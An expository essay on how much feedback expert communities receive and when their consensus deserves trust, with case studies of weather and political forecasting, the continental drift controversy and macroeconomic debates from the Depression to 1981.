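Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked almost 13 million American rain forecasts against two years of records from 734 weather stations. Bickel and colleagues give separate figures for the region that includes California and Nevada. When the Weather Channel, a television network, gave a 10 percent chance of rain there, it rained 11 percent of the time. At 30 percent it rained 34 percent of the time, at 50 percent half the time, and at 90 percent nine times in ten. (The 60 percent forecasts did worse, with rain only 46 percent of the time.)

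A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who gave the long-run frequency of rain every day would be perfectly calibrated without telling anyone anything new. Compared with that baseline, the US National Weather Service's forecasts for the cooler half of the year had an average squared error 47 percent smaller one day ahead and 33 percent smaller three days ahead. The Weather Channel's forecasts for eight and nine days ahead were worse than the baseline.

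Prompt feedback is also wasted if nobody uses it. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008), an earlier study of 42 places, found that when the channel gave a 20 percent chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5 percent of the time. The channel's forecasters changed the verbal description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the probability to match. Bickel and Kim suspect that this procedure caused the error.

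Political experts seldom get results this clear, so the psychologist Philip Tetlock set out to produce some. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). The project ran for almost 20 years, according to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's book. For each question the experts divided their confidence among three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining strength at the next election.

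The experts barely did better than someone who gave each outcome one chance in three, and they were no better in their own specialty than outside it. They easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but they did worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same, and much worse than statistical models. The economist Bryan Caplan has objected that the questions were hard and that the answer options left out absurd ones, which experts would have avoided. That is a fair defence against the comparison with equal odds, but it doesn't explain why the experts did worse than the simple rules, which were tested on the same questions.

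The experts also learned little from the results they did get. When an outcome surprised them, those who relied on one big theory changed their minds by only 19 percent of the amount Bayes' rule required, compared with 59 percent for those who drew on many smaller ideas. A common excuse was that the predicted event had nearly happened.

Kahneman and Klein took Tetlock's results as evidence that long-term political forecasting is impossible, but people can forecast political events over shorter periods. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of political events. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most of these events were between a month and a year away.

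Tetlock and Mellers's own team won. In the first two years, its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50 percent in 86 percent of daily forecasts, including those made just before a question closed, when the answer was often obvious. The method beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60 percent. Tetlock and colleagues attribute gains of about 10 percent each to training and teamwork, and 35 percent to better ways of combining answers. The top 2 percent of forecasters, whom the project put into elite teams, kept their lead the following year. Overconfidence was about as low as among weather forecasters.

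A good record in one tournament doesn't guarantee success in another. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* describes a later contest in which one team's relative score was four times better than that of the designated top forecasters. The organisers could identify good forecasters and improve their formula only because results kept coming in. They couldn't have done so with questions that take fifty years to resolve, and the tournaments provide no direct evidence that the same forecasters would do well on those questions.

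### A feedback checklist

These cases suggest six things to check about any claim that experts agree on. The table applies them to a chess player and a professional stock picker.

| What to check | Chess player | Stock picker |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before an answer | Minutes or hours | Prices change daily, but a bet on a company may take years |
| Clarity of the answer | High: analysis afterwards usually finds the mistake | Low: luck swamps skill in any one year |
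| Number of independent trials | Thousands of games | A few dozen years, with shares that rise and fall together |
| Ability to intervene | High: the player can replay a position with another move | Low: nobody can rerun the year with one thing changed |
| Closeness of what is measured to what matters | Identical: the aim is to win | Close: clients want to beat the market |
| Cost of error to the expert | A lost game and a lower rating | Clients may leave, but fees come in during bad years too |

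The more luck affects each result, the more results it takes to detect skill. Suppose a chess player wins 60 percent of games against equally rated opponents, ignoring draws. Over 100 games, luck typically moves a player's score by about 5 percentage points, so a score 10 points above even is hard to attribute to luck. At four games a day, 100 games take less than a month. Now suppose a stock picker beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and luck typically moves each year's result by 10 points. Over n years, luck typically moves the average by 10/√n points, so it takes 100 years for the 2-point lead to be twice the effect of luck, as it is in the chess example.

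Counting each share as a separate trial adds less feedback than it seems to. If a stock picker holds 50 shares, mostly in banks, and the correlation between the shares' results is 0.2, the formula for the effective number of experts gives only 4.6 independent trials. Similarly, macroeconomists get new figures every month but only occasionally get a recession to test their forecasts on.

A low score on one line can outweigh high scores on several others, so adding up the scores would be a mistake. Stock pickers get exact prices every day, and the prices measure nearly the right thing, but we can learn very little from them about the pickers' skill. A field can sometimes make up for a weakness, though. Astronomers can't move the planets, but they are among Shanteau's successful experts, presumably because the planets move in regular ways and astronomers can observe them repeatedly.

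When a field's measurements are good, it is easy to overlook how closely they relate to the outcome of interest. Diet researchers, for instance, can measure a change in cholesterol within weeks but may need decades to count deaths.

Experts should be more careful when they face consequences for their errors. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters and engineers, who face clear feedback and direct consequences, typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence. Tetlock's political experts agreed to take part in his study only after he promised them anonymity. But experts have to be penalized for being wrong, rather than merely for disagreeing with their colleagues.

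### What logic and consistency checks can catch

The checklist may seem unfair to theorists, who can find mistakes without experiments. If a derivation leads to a contradiction, something in it is wrong, and the theorist may notice the problem the same day.

Such checks catch errors if people carry them out. Kahneman and Klein describe a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind for the ball is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. About half the students tested at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong, although adding the two prices would have exposed the mistake.

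Removing an inconsistency doesn't necessarily make a judgement more accurate. Tetlock asked some of his experts whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. He then split the possibilities into detailed scenarios, and the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average. When the flexible experts, who drew on many ideas, adjusted their figures to total 1, their forecasts were less accurate than before the exercise.

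Passing a consistency check is also weaker evidence if theorists can keep revising a theory until it passes. Suppose true theories always pass and false ones pass 20 percent of the time on the first attempt, so that passing has a likelihood ratio of 5. If 80 percent of false theories eventually pass after revision while remaining false, the ratio falls to 1.25.

A correct proof can settle a mathematical question completely, because a theorem is only the claim that a conclusion follows from certain axioms. For an unproved conjecture, mathematicians have only partial checks, such as the cases worked out so far. Economists who use a theorem in a model still have to find out whether its assumptions hold in an actual economy. Logic can show them that two assumptions conflict, but not which one is false, and even assumptions that are all compatible may be false.

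### Feedback on small questions and on the central one

The checklist should be applied to individual claims rather than to whole professions. Kahneman and Klein think professionals are normally skilled at some of their tasks but not others, which they call "fractionated expertise". A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but not whether its shares are underpriced. Psychotherapists and intelligence analysts may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements but very little on their long-term ones. Kahneman and Klein see fractionated expertise as a cause of overconfidence, because neither professionals nor observers can easily tell which tasks the professionals are skilled at.

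Even closely related questions can differ in how much feedback they get. Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, collected 771 sets of forecasts from 14 weather forecasters in St. Louis. The forecasters gave reliable chances of rain at particular points. This was close to their regular work, where they could check their forecasts against an official rain gauge. Winkler and Murphy also asked for the chance of rain at at least one of 20 gauges around the city. The forecasters had no routine feedback on this question, and their estimates were considerably too low. Many of these estimates were also inconsistent with the same forecasters' estimates for single points.

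A field can get much less feedback on its central claim than on its everyday work when that claim is about something its members never observe. Surgeons who performed Halsted's radical mastectomy soon saw whether a patient recovered from the operation, but they couldn't tell from their own patients whether a smaller operation would have saved as many lives. Alignment researchers are in a similar position because they can test only today's models.

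Experts' success on small questions supports their central claim only to the extent that they would have had less success if the claim were false. Halsted's operation would have gone just as smoothly whether or not it saved more lives than milder surgery. A surgeon's long record of successful operations was therefore no evidence that it did (a likelihood ratio of 1).

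## Continental drift, 1912 to 1968

Geologists in the 1920s got good feedback on much of their work. They could check a map against the next outcrop, or test a guess about oil by drilling. But they got almost no feedback on whether continents move, because the movement is only a few centimetres a year and no instrument of the time could detect it. Most geologists, especially American ones, rejected the idea until the 1960s. They were wrong, and people who distrust consensus often cite the case. But it is less clear than the usual story suggests exactly what the geologists agreed on and how many of them agreed.

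### Wegener's evidence and his mistakes

In 1910, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener noticed in an atlas how well the two sides of the South Atlantic match. In 1912 he proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. He expanded the idea into a book, published in 1915 and translated into English in 1924.

*Continental Drift* (O'Hara, 2018) reviews the evidence in Wegener's book. The Cape Mountains of South Africa run west to the sea and resume south of Buenos Aires, and ancient rocks in Brazil match others on the African coast. Wegener compared this to a torn newspaper whose lines of print line up across the tear. Identical fossils of the fern *Glossopteris* occur across the southern continents and India. Glaciers also left deposits in all these places at about the same time, although some of the deposits are now in the tropics. If the continents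 were then together around the South Pole, one ice cap could explain all the deposits.

Other geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean. Wegener pointed out that continental rock is lighter than the material beneath it and floats on it, a principle called isostasy, so a land bridge could not have sunk to the ocean floor.

Wegener also made serious mistakes. He thought the North Atlantic had opened within the last few million years, which is far too late, and on that assumption he matched glacial debris in Europe with debris in North America. Explorers had determined the longitude of Sabine Island, in East Greenland, in 1823, 1870 and 1906. Wegener inferred from the differences between their results that Greenland was moving west by about 30 metres a year, according to *Wegener Theory*, a 1934 newspaper report. The Atlantic actually widens by about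 2.5 centimetres a year, so his figure was more than a thousand times too high.

Danish surveyors measured the longitude of a site in western Greenland in 1927 and again in 1936, with a much better instrument, and got practically the same result. The site should have moved about 270 metres at Wegener's rate, but it actually moved about 20 centimetres, which was too little for them to detect. Their result refuted his figure but was not evidence against drift itself.

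Wegener suggested that tidal forces pushed the continents west and that a force due to the Earth's equatorial bulge pulled them towards the equator. The Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that both forces were far too weak. *Radioactivity and Earth movements*, by the British geologist Arthur Holmes, reports that the tidal force would have to be ten billion times stronger, and that it would then stop the Earth's rotation in about a year. Jeffreys also argued that the ocean floor was too strong for continents to plough through. According to Linda Hall Library's *Harold Jeffreys* (2020), his 1924 textbook gave drift one paragraph in an appendix and called it "impossible".

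### New York, 1926

The American Association of Petroleum Geologists debated drift in New York on 15 November 1926. Willem van Waterschoot van der Gracht, an oil executive sympathetic to Wegener, organised the meeting, and the papers appeared in van Waterschoot van der Gracht, Willis and Chamberlin's *Theory of continental drift* (1928). O'Hara counts fourteen participants, ten of them American. Seven of the Americans opposed drift and one supported it.

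Some of their objections were specific and could be checked. Charles Schuchert (1928), in *The Hypothesis of Continental Displacement*, found misfits of up to 1,500 miles when he tried to reassemble the continents. Joining Newfoundland to Ireland opened a 600-mile gap between Alaska and Siberia, where animals were supposed to have crossed. He also reported that the two sides of the Atlantic shared at most 5 percent of their fossil species, when a single continent should have given 50 to 75 percent. Wegener replied that the Alaskan gap closes if North America rotates instead of sliding sideways. Another critic correctly called the matching of the glacial debris "ludicrous".

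Other critics objected to the way Wegener worked. Edward Berry complained that he selected his evidence and argued like an advocate. INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift* reprints a remark by Rollin Chamberlin of Chicago, who called the hypothesis "foot-loose" because it took liberties with the globe and was less tied down by awkward facts than its rivals. The Mountain Mystery's *Those who can’t, teach…* (2014) recounts that Chamberlin also quoted a colleague who said that believing Wegener would mean forgetting seventy years of geology and starting again. Having to discard so much earlier work is a reason to want strong evidence, but it also gives a profession a reason to resist a true theory.

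The seven-to-one split was less decisive than it sounds. The critics agreed that Wegener's account was wrong in its dates, forces and fit, but much less on whether continents had moved at all. Schuchert conceded at the end of his paper that the continents appeared to have moved horizontally, though he left the distance and directions to future research. According to the historian Naomi Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, his Yale colleague Chester Longwell, whom O'Hara also lists among the opponents, said in 1926 that the hypothesis in its general form promised to solve "certain troublesome enigmas". Many participants thought that a version by the Irish physicist John Joly, in which radioactive heat periodically melts the layer under the continents, deserved more work.

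Opposition to drift hardened after the meeting. *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that the meeting itself mattered far less than the 1928 volume, and that a few senior geologists then made a concerted effort to defeat the theory. Schuchert and Bailey Willis of Stanford published coordinated articles in 1932 that replaced the old broad land bridges with narrow ones like the Isthmus of Panama. These had supposedly risen and sunk as needed to explain the fossils. No other evidence supported them, but the idea was popular and removed one of the main arguments for drift.

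Schuchert, Willis and Longwell also wrote textbooks. In *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969*, Allan Krill (2011) argues that students learned from such books to take fixed continents for granted. Krill set out to find a scandal, so his account of motives calls for some caution, but the textbooks are a plausible reason why geologists' judgements were correlated.

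### A regional consensus

Opinion was different elsewhere. A British meeting at Hull in 1923 was lively and reached no conclusion. In Switzerland, Émile Argand explained the Alps by a collision between Africa and Europe. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit had mapped rocks at home for nearly two decades. In 1923 he spent five months in Brazil, Paraguay and Argentina, with American funding, to test whether the rocks there matched. He concluded in 1927 that the similarities favoured drift.

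Holmes proposed a better mechanism in the late 1920s. Radioactive elements heat the mantle, the thick layer of rock beneath the crust. Holmes argued that the mantle can behave as a solid during an earthquake and still flow over millions of years, so hot material rises, spreads sideways and sinks again, dragging the continents with it. He estimated that they moved about 5 centimetres a year, and that the Atlantic would have taken at least 100 million years to form. Both figures are of the right order of magnitude. But Holmes called the estimate rough and said a full quantitative treatment was not yet feasible, so critics could fairly reply that the currents were possible but unproved.

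Why were Americans so much more hostile? Lack of a mechanism cannot be the whole answer, because Jeffreys's calculations were equally good on both sides of the Atlantic. Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, says it was not the answer at all, and gives three other reasons:

- American geologists valued the "method of multiple working hypotheses", which meant collecting observations and weighing several explanations against them. Wegener stated his theory in the first chapter and then argued for it, which they thought was bad science.
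- American surveyors had predicted variations in gravity across the United States very precisely by assuming that the crust compensates for mountains through differences in density. Drift implied that the crust also varied in thickness, which contradicted the model they trusted.
- Historical geologists interpreted the past by analogy with the present. If continents had moved through climate zones and altered the climate as they went, the present became a less reliable guide.

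Like the successful operations of Halsted's surgeons, the surveyors' good predictions favoured their model only if its rival would have done worse.

Henry Frankel's four-volume history *The Continental Drift Controversy* (2012), which draws on decades of correspondence with the participants, makes the geologists look more reasonable. In his account, every theory, whether it held that continents moved or stayed fixed, faced difficulties that its opponents had pointed out and its supporters had not resolved. Geologists preferred whichever theory worked best for their own region and specialty, and they changed their minds when one side found a solution with no recognised difficulties.

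The two accounts differ on how much weight an outsider should have given the American rejection of drift. If Oreskes is right, Americans would probably have rejected drift in the 1920s whether or not it was true, so their rejection had a likelihood ratio near 1. If Frankel is right, the rejection reflected real defects in the evidence and deserved some weight. O'Hara's simpler explanation, which fits Frankel's, is that the best evidence was in the southern hemisphere and few Americans had seen it. Reginald Daly of Harvard, the strongest American supporter of drift, had been to South Africa.

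Oreskes has a good point against Frankel, though. Wegener's critics were holding drift to a stricter standard than other ideas. As du Toit pointed out, geologists of the time accepted ice ages and the huge overturned folds of the Alps without knowing what caused them. But American geologists accepted plate tectonics in the 1960s, although it was just as sweeping as Wegener's theory. Oreskes replies that they had loosened their earlier commitments by then. American geologists probably took so long to accept drift both because the early evidence was unfamiliar and flawed and because of their habits of method.

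### Magnetism in rocks

The argument stood still for two decades after the 1930s because neither side had a new test. One came from physicists studying the history of the Earth's magnetic field. When lava cools, its iron minerals lock in the direction of the field at that place. The field is horizontal at the equator and vertical at the poles, and its tilt in between gives the latitude:

tan(latitude) = ½ × tan(tilt)

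A rock with a magnetic tilt of 49 degrees therefore formed at a latitude of about 30 degrees. If it now lies at 50 degrees, either the continent has moved about 2,200 kilometres towards the pole or the pole has moved.

To test whether the magnetic pole or the continents had moved, physicists used rocks from different continents to make separate plots of where the pole appeared to have been over time. If only the pole had moved, all continents should give the same path. In 1956 the British geophysicist Keith Runcorn showed that Europe and North America gave different paths, and that the difference disappeared if the two continents were placed together, closing the Atlantic. Magnetic results from India indicated that it had once been 4,000 to 5,000 kilometres further south.

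Runcorn, who had doubted drift, now accepted it, but most geologists did not. According to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, many were unfamiliar with the method, and disagreement among the specialists gave the rest a reason to wait. The doubts had some basis, since later heating or weathering can overwrite a rock's original magnetism. According to one review, a rapidly changing magnetic field might explain the results more plausibly than large-scale drift.

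### The sea floor

The decisive evidence came from the oceans, where almost nobody had been able to look in Wegener's time. Around 1960 the American geologist Harry Hess revived Holmes's idea of convection currents and proposed that new ocean floor forms along underwater ridges, moves away on both sides and sinks at deep trenches. Robert Dietz named this sea-floor spreading.

Geophysicists had by then shown that the Earth's magnetic field sometimes reverses. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, and independently Lawrence Morley in Canada, realized that if Hess was right, the seafloor should carry parallel stripes of alternating magnetism, arranged symmetrically on either side of a ridge. Lava at the ridge records the current direction of the field and then moves outwards. Vine and Matthews published the idea in 1963. Morley submitted it that year to *Nature* and then to the *Journal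 of Geophysical Research*, and both rejected it.

The prediction was risky because it left so little to adjust. The most recent reversal happened 0.78 million years ago. If the floor that recorded it lies 35 kilometres from the ridge, the spreading rate is:

35 km ÷ 0.78 million years ≈ 45 km per million years ≈ 4.5 cm a year

The sea floor on each side of the ridge moves away from it at about 4.5 centimetres a year, so the two sides separate at about 9 centimetres a year. If the rate stayed constant, it also determines where the older stripes should be. A reversal 2.58 million years ago, for example, should appear about 116 kilometres from the ridge on both sides. In 1966 Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published a magnetic profile recorded across a ridge in the South Pacific on the nineteenth cruise of the research ship *Eltanin*. The two halves of the profile were nearly mirror images,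 and the stripes matched the dated reversals in lavas on land.

Earthquakes provided a separate test. Long faults cut across the ridges and offset them sideways. On the older view, the fault had pulled apart a ridge that was once straight, so the ground on either side should still be slipping in the direction of the offset. In 1965 the Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson pointed out that if new seafloor is spreading from both pieces of the ridge, the ground between them should slip in the opposite direction. In 1967 Lynn Sykes checked ten earthquakes on such faults, and in all ten the ground had slipped in the direction Wilson predicted. If the directions had been random, this would happen about one time in a thousand.

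In 1967 and 1968 Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker, and separately Jason Morgan, showed that the movements could be described as rotations of rigid plates on a sphere, the theory known as plate tectonics.

### How fast geologists changed their minds

Papers from a Royal Society symposium, published in 1965, show that many geologists were still unpersuaded of continental drift in Europe, and more so in North America. *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance*, in Science News, reports that by April 1967 geologists were split between those who found the evidence "formidable" and those who thought it fell short of proof. In August 1967, 114 people met at Gander in Newfoundland to compare the rocks on the two sides of the North Atlantic. They concluded informally that most of the geology supported drift but did not prove it, according to *Geology along the North Atlantic*. Forty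 years earlier, Schuchert had compared Newfoundland with Ireland and found few similarities.

By the early 1970s plate tectonics was the unifying theory of the earth sciences. The physicist James Trefil estimates that the switch took less than five years. These are observers' impressions rather than head counts, and some people never switched. Linda Hall Library notes that the section on drift in Jeffreys's 1970 edition was virtually unchanged from 1959. Still, the profession had resisted drift for forty years and accepted it quickly once there were clear results, which suggests that the lack of feedback had sustained the old view at least as much as stubbornness had.

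Jeffreys was right that Wegener's forces could not move a continent and that continents do not plough through the ocean floor. In plate tectonics, the floor moves with them. But he wrongly inferred that the continents had not moved. His calculation excluded two causes, and a third was already in print by the time he repeated his objections in later editions. He was an expert on the forces, but his readers also deferred to him on whether the continents had moved, a historical question on which the field geologists had better evidence.

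### What a careful outsider should have believed

This example starts with a reader who thinks there is a one in ten chance that continents have moved thousands of kilometres relative to one another. The likelihood ratios below are rough, and probably a little generous to drift, because anyone choosing them now knows that the continents moved.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds on drift | Confidence |
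|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Matching rocks, fossils and glacial deposits | 6 | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| No adequate force known | 2/3 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Most experts opposed (1930) | 3/4 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Different polar paths (1958) | 6 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Magnetic stripes (end of 1966) | 50 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

In 1930, the lack of a known force that could move continents should have lowered the probability of drift only modestly, since geologists had often recognised an event long before they could explain it. The experts' opposition should also have lowered it only a little, because it rested partly on the same missing force, which the table already counts, and was much weaker outside the United States. A reader who thought the fossils were weaker evidence might have put the probability at 10 percent. An estimate of 1 percent would have been hard to justify, and even Huemer's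 rule of deferring to experts would have led a reader who considered opinion abroad to suspend judgement.

The figure for 1958 is the most debatable. Someone who distrusted the magnetism of old rocks could reasonably have stayed below 50 percent, but not at the 1930 level, because the new results didn't depend on Wegener's fossils or his reading of the coastlines. By the end of 1966 the evidence had become very strong, but the profession was still divided. For a year or two, anyone who waited for a consensus would have been less accurate than someone who could follow the *Eltanin* profile.

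## Macroeconomics from the Depression to the 2020s

Macroeconomists, who study output, employment and inflation in whole economies, rarely get a result as clear as the *Eltanin* profile. Their field does badly on most items in the feedback checklist. The United States had only twelve recessions between 1948 and 2020. Their causes varied, from high interest rates and oil prices to failing banks and a pandemic, and economists cannot rerun any of those years with a different budget.

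Policy can also hide its own effects. Suppose a central bank cut interest rates just enough to prevent every recession it saw coming. Interest rates would move up and down while output grew steadily, and a careless reader of the data would conclude that interest rates don't matter. The forecasters who had warned of those recessions would look wrong. People may also change their behaviour once they understand a policy, so a pattern in the data can disappear when a government tries to use it.

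### Advice in the Depression

Under the gold standard, a central bank promised to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed price. A country losing gold therefore had to restrict credit, even in a slump. US output in current dollars fell by almost half between 1929 and 1932, according to Edwards's *Academics as Economic Advisers* (2015). Most governments still tried to keep their currencies on gold and balance their budgets. In January 1933, the Taranaki Daily News' *Programme for Recovery* (1933) reported that 20 outstanding American economists had written an open letter to Franklin Roosevelt, the president-elect. Their "minimum programme" for recovery was lowering tariffs, settling war debts and keeping the gold standard.

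Roosevelt took the United States off the gold standard in April 1933. Edwards finds that Roosevelt and his advisers had no formal plan to do so during the campaign and didn't fully understand how a devaluation would work. But they were willing to experiment, and most economic historians now think leaving gold was the turning point in the Depression.

The evidence on the devaluations of the 1930s took half a century to assemble. In *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, Eichengreen and Sachs (1984) could still write that scholars "almost universally dismissed or condemned" them. The paper compared Western European countries by how far each had cut the gold value of its currency by 1935. Its fitted line put industrial production 13 percent above its 1929 level for a country that devalued by 41 percent, as Britain did, and 15 percent below for a country that had not devalued, like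 France.

Eichengreen and Sachs argue that devaluation led to recovery rather than the reverse, since devaluation came first in every case. They also argue that a country's attachment to gold depended largely on its history in the 1920s. The French had been through a frightening inflation and would not consider devaluing before 1936, however bad the slump became. Because countries did not choose their policies according to how fast they were about to grow, comparing them is something like an experiment. Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke (2020) extended the comparison to 27 countries in *The Ends of 27 Big Depressions*, using more than 230,000 monthly and quarterly observations. They found that people expected higher inflation after their country left gold, which made borrowing cheaper in real terms. Several statistical methods for separating cause from correlation gave the same answer.

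Irwin (2014), in *Who Anticipated the Great Depression?*, writes that the gold-based explanation of the Depression had become a "consensus view" among economic historians. The Swedish economist Gustav Cassel had given much the same explanation in advance, warning from 1920 on that if central banks competed for gold, prices would fall and a severe depression would follow. Cassel was arguably the most famous economist in the world at the time. Irwin suggests that he lost influence partly because he had also predicted a shortage of newly mined gold that turned out less serious than he feared.

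The orthodox advice was never unanimous. Laidler and Sandilands, in *An Early Harvard Memorandum on anti-Depression Policies*, publish a plan that three young Harvard economists completed in January 1932. The three wanted the central bank to buy bonds on a large scale and the government to run substantial deficits. Later that month, 24 economists at a Chicago conference sent President Hoover recommendations that supported bond purchases just as strongly, but supported deficits less strongly. Joseph Schumpeter, also at Harvard, argued that such measures would only prolong the slump. Lauchlin Currie, one of the three who wrote the Harvard plan, said in *Memorandum on the Depression* (1932) that "a great number of economists" favoured prompt action. An outsider who heard only from the 20 letter-writers of 1933 would have overestimated how much economists agreed.

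The advice to balance budgets never got an equally good test. Hoover and Roosevelt both ran deficits, but these were small compared with the collapse in spending, so the 1930s provide much less evidence about what large deficits would have done.

### The Phillips curve

In 1958 the New Zealand economist A. W. Phillips compared unemployment with wage growth in Britain from 1861 to 1957. He fitted a curve to the years before 1914 and found that most of the later years lay close to it. When unemployment was low, wages rose fast. The curve implied that wages would stop rising at about 5.5 percent unemployment. At about 2.5 percent they would rise roughly as fast as productivity, which would keep prices stable.

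In *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*, the leading American economists Samuelson and Solow (1960) drew a similar curve for the United States, with price inflation in place of wage growth. They called it a "menu of choice". By their rough estimate, prices would be stable at 5 to 6 percent unemployment, while 3 percent unemployment would bring inflation of 4 to 5 percent a year.

Milton Friedman attacked the idea of a lasting menu in his presidential address to the American Economic Association in December 1967, published as Friedman (1968), in *The Role of Monetary Policy*. Edmund Phelps made a similar objection at about the same time. Mankiw and Reis (2018), in *Friedman's Presidential Address in the Evolution of Macroeconomic Thought*, point out that neither cited the other. The objection was that workers and firms set wages with an eye to the inflation they expect. If prices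 rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. Once workers notice, they ask for more, and the extra jobs disappear. Unemployment then returns to what Friedman called its natural rate, the level it tends towards when people's expectations are correct. In symbols:

π = πᵉ − b(u − u*)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, u is unemployment, u* is its natural rate, and b measures how strongly inflation responds to the gap between the two. Suppose that the natural rate is 5 percent, that b is 1, and that people always expect last year's inflation, which was 2 percent. A government now holds unemployment at 3 percent:

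| Year | Expected inflation | Unemployment | Actual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 2 + 2 = 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 3% | 4 + 2 = 6% |
| 3 | 6% | 3% | 6 + 2 = 8% |

If the government gives up in year 4 and lets unemployment return to 5 percent, inflation stays at 8 percent, because everyone now expects that. Getting inflation back to 2 percent would take, for example, two years of unemployment at 8 percent.

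The objection may also explain why Phillips's curve had looked so stable. Britain was on the gold standard during the years he fitted, and prices had no lasting upward trend. People had little reason to expect inflation, so πᵉ hardly moved.

Economists accepted only part of this at first. Sargent and Robert Hall recount in *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address* (2017) that economists quickly added expected inflation to their equations, but initially estimated that it raised actual inflation less than one for one. If only half of expected inflation passed into actual inflation, the government in the table would see inflation of 3 percent, then 3.5, and it would level off at 4. The government could then still keep unemployment lower by accepting higher inflation. The dispute therefore depended on how much of expected inflation passed into actual inflation,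 which data from decades of low inflation could not determine.

The 1970s provided better data. US unemployment fell to 3.5 percent in 1969 while inflation rose to about 5.5 percent, roughly as the Phillips curve implied. In 1975 unemployment was 8.5 percent and inflation was 9 percent, a combination that did not fit the curve. Oil prices had quadrupled in between, so the decade was not a clean test of Friedman and Phelps's theory. But they had described in advance how the curve would shift, and according to Sargent and Hall, economists came to agree that expected inflation passes through fully to actual inflation. Mankiw and Reis report that most macroeconomists still accept the natural rate of unemployment, although some think a long recession can raise it.

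In the address, Friedman also recommended that central banks keep the quantity of money growing at a steady rate. Mankiw and Reis think today's macroeconomists would reject this part most strongly, because the ratio of national income to the quantity of money has been too unstable.

### Lucas's critique

In 1976 Robert Lucas turned the failure of the Phillips curve into a general argument. An economist in the example above might have data only from years when people expected 2 percent inflation. In those years, inflation was 1 percent when unemployment was 6 percent, 2 percent when it was 5, and 3 percent when it was 4. The data fit a straight line perfectly, so the economist advises the government that 3 percent unemployment will bring 4 percent inflation. The forecast is exactly right in the first year of the new policy, 2 points too low in the second, and 4 points too low in the third.

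Lucas argued that any statistical model estimated under one policy can fail to predict the effects of another, because people's decisions depend partly on the policy they expect. A profession can therefore agree on models it has checked against a great deal of data and still be wrong about what a new policy would do. Economists responded by building models of how people make decisions, but these need assumptions too. In the 1970s the usual assumption was that everyone forecasts as well as the model itself. Mankiw and Reis note that macroeconomists now often question this assumption and have not agreed on a replacement.

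### How many economists believed in the menu?

Historians dispute how much truth there is in the textbook story that the profession accepted the Phillips curve as a menu, governments chose inflation from it, and Friedman proved everyone wrong. Forder (2010), in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, denies that Samuelson and Solow presented the curve as stable and exploitable, or that their paper did much to cause inflationary policy. They had warned that the curve might shift, partly through expectations. Magness, in *Historical Revision and the alleged “myth” of an exploitable Phillips Curve*, objects that Forder relies on typical academic hedges, which let Samuelson and Solow disown a view that readers took from them. Mankiw and Reis mostly side with Magness on this, since they think most readers concluded that the menu held in the long run as well as the short.

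Forder seems to be right about the text, and a published warning shows that the idea of shifting expectations was available before Friedman. Economists of the 1960s probably shared only a habit of treating the shift as a minor complication. That is weaker than a consensus that inflation permanently raises employment, so the 1970s are weaker evidence against consensus in general.

### The 364 economists

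By 1981 British inflation had been above 20 percent within the previous year, and unemployment was rising quickly. Margaret Thatcher's government nevertheless raised taxes in its March Budget by about 2 percent of national output. Booth (2006), in *Were 364 Economists All Wrong?*, reprints the protest that 364 university economists then signed. They held that:

- economic theory and evidence gave no basis for the belief that squeezing demand would bring inflation permanently under control and so lead to an automatic recovery;
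- the policies would deepen the depression, erode industry and threaten social and political stability;
- there were alternatives;
- the government should reject monetarism, the doctrine that it should control inflation through the quantity of money.

The signatories included 76 present or past professors and most of the government's chief economic advisers since the war. Nicolaides (1981), in *Open Letters to Governments*, estimates that they made up roughly a quarter of those teaching economics in British universities, though 55 of the 60 economists at Cambridge signed. Tim Congdon, a monetarist who opposed the protest, believes the overwhelming majority agreed with it, but nobody polled the economists who didn't sign. The Cambridge organisers had circulated the text as term was ending, and hoped its wording would "command wide agreement".

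Some signatories did not agree with all of the statement. Stephen Nickell, later a member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, writes in *The Budget of 1981 Was Over the Top* (2006) that he did not entirely like the first and last points. He signed because it was "the only show in town" and he thought policy was too tight.

Output began to grow soon afterwards, and critics have treated this as a refutation ever since. Nickell replies that a depression deepens whenever output grows more slowly than its trend. On one standard measure, unemployment rose to 12.5 percent in 1983 and didn't fall below 11 percent until 1987. He accepts that the government had to raise unemployment above its natural rate to bring inflation down, as in the equation above, but thinks it raised unemployment much more than necessary.

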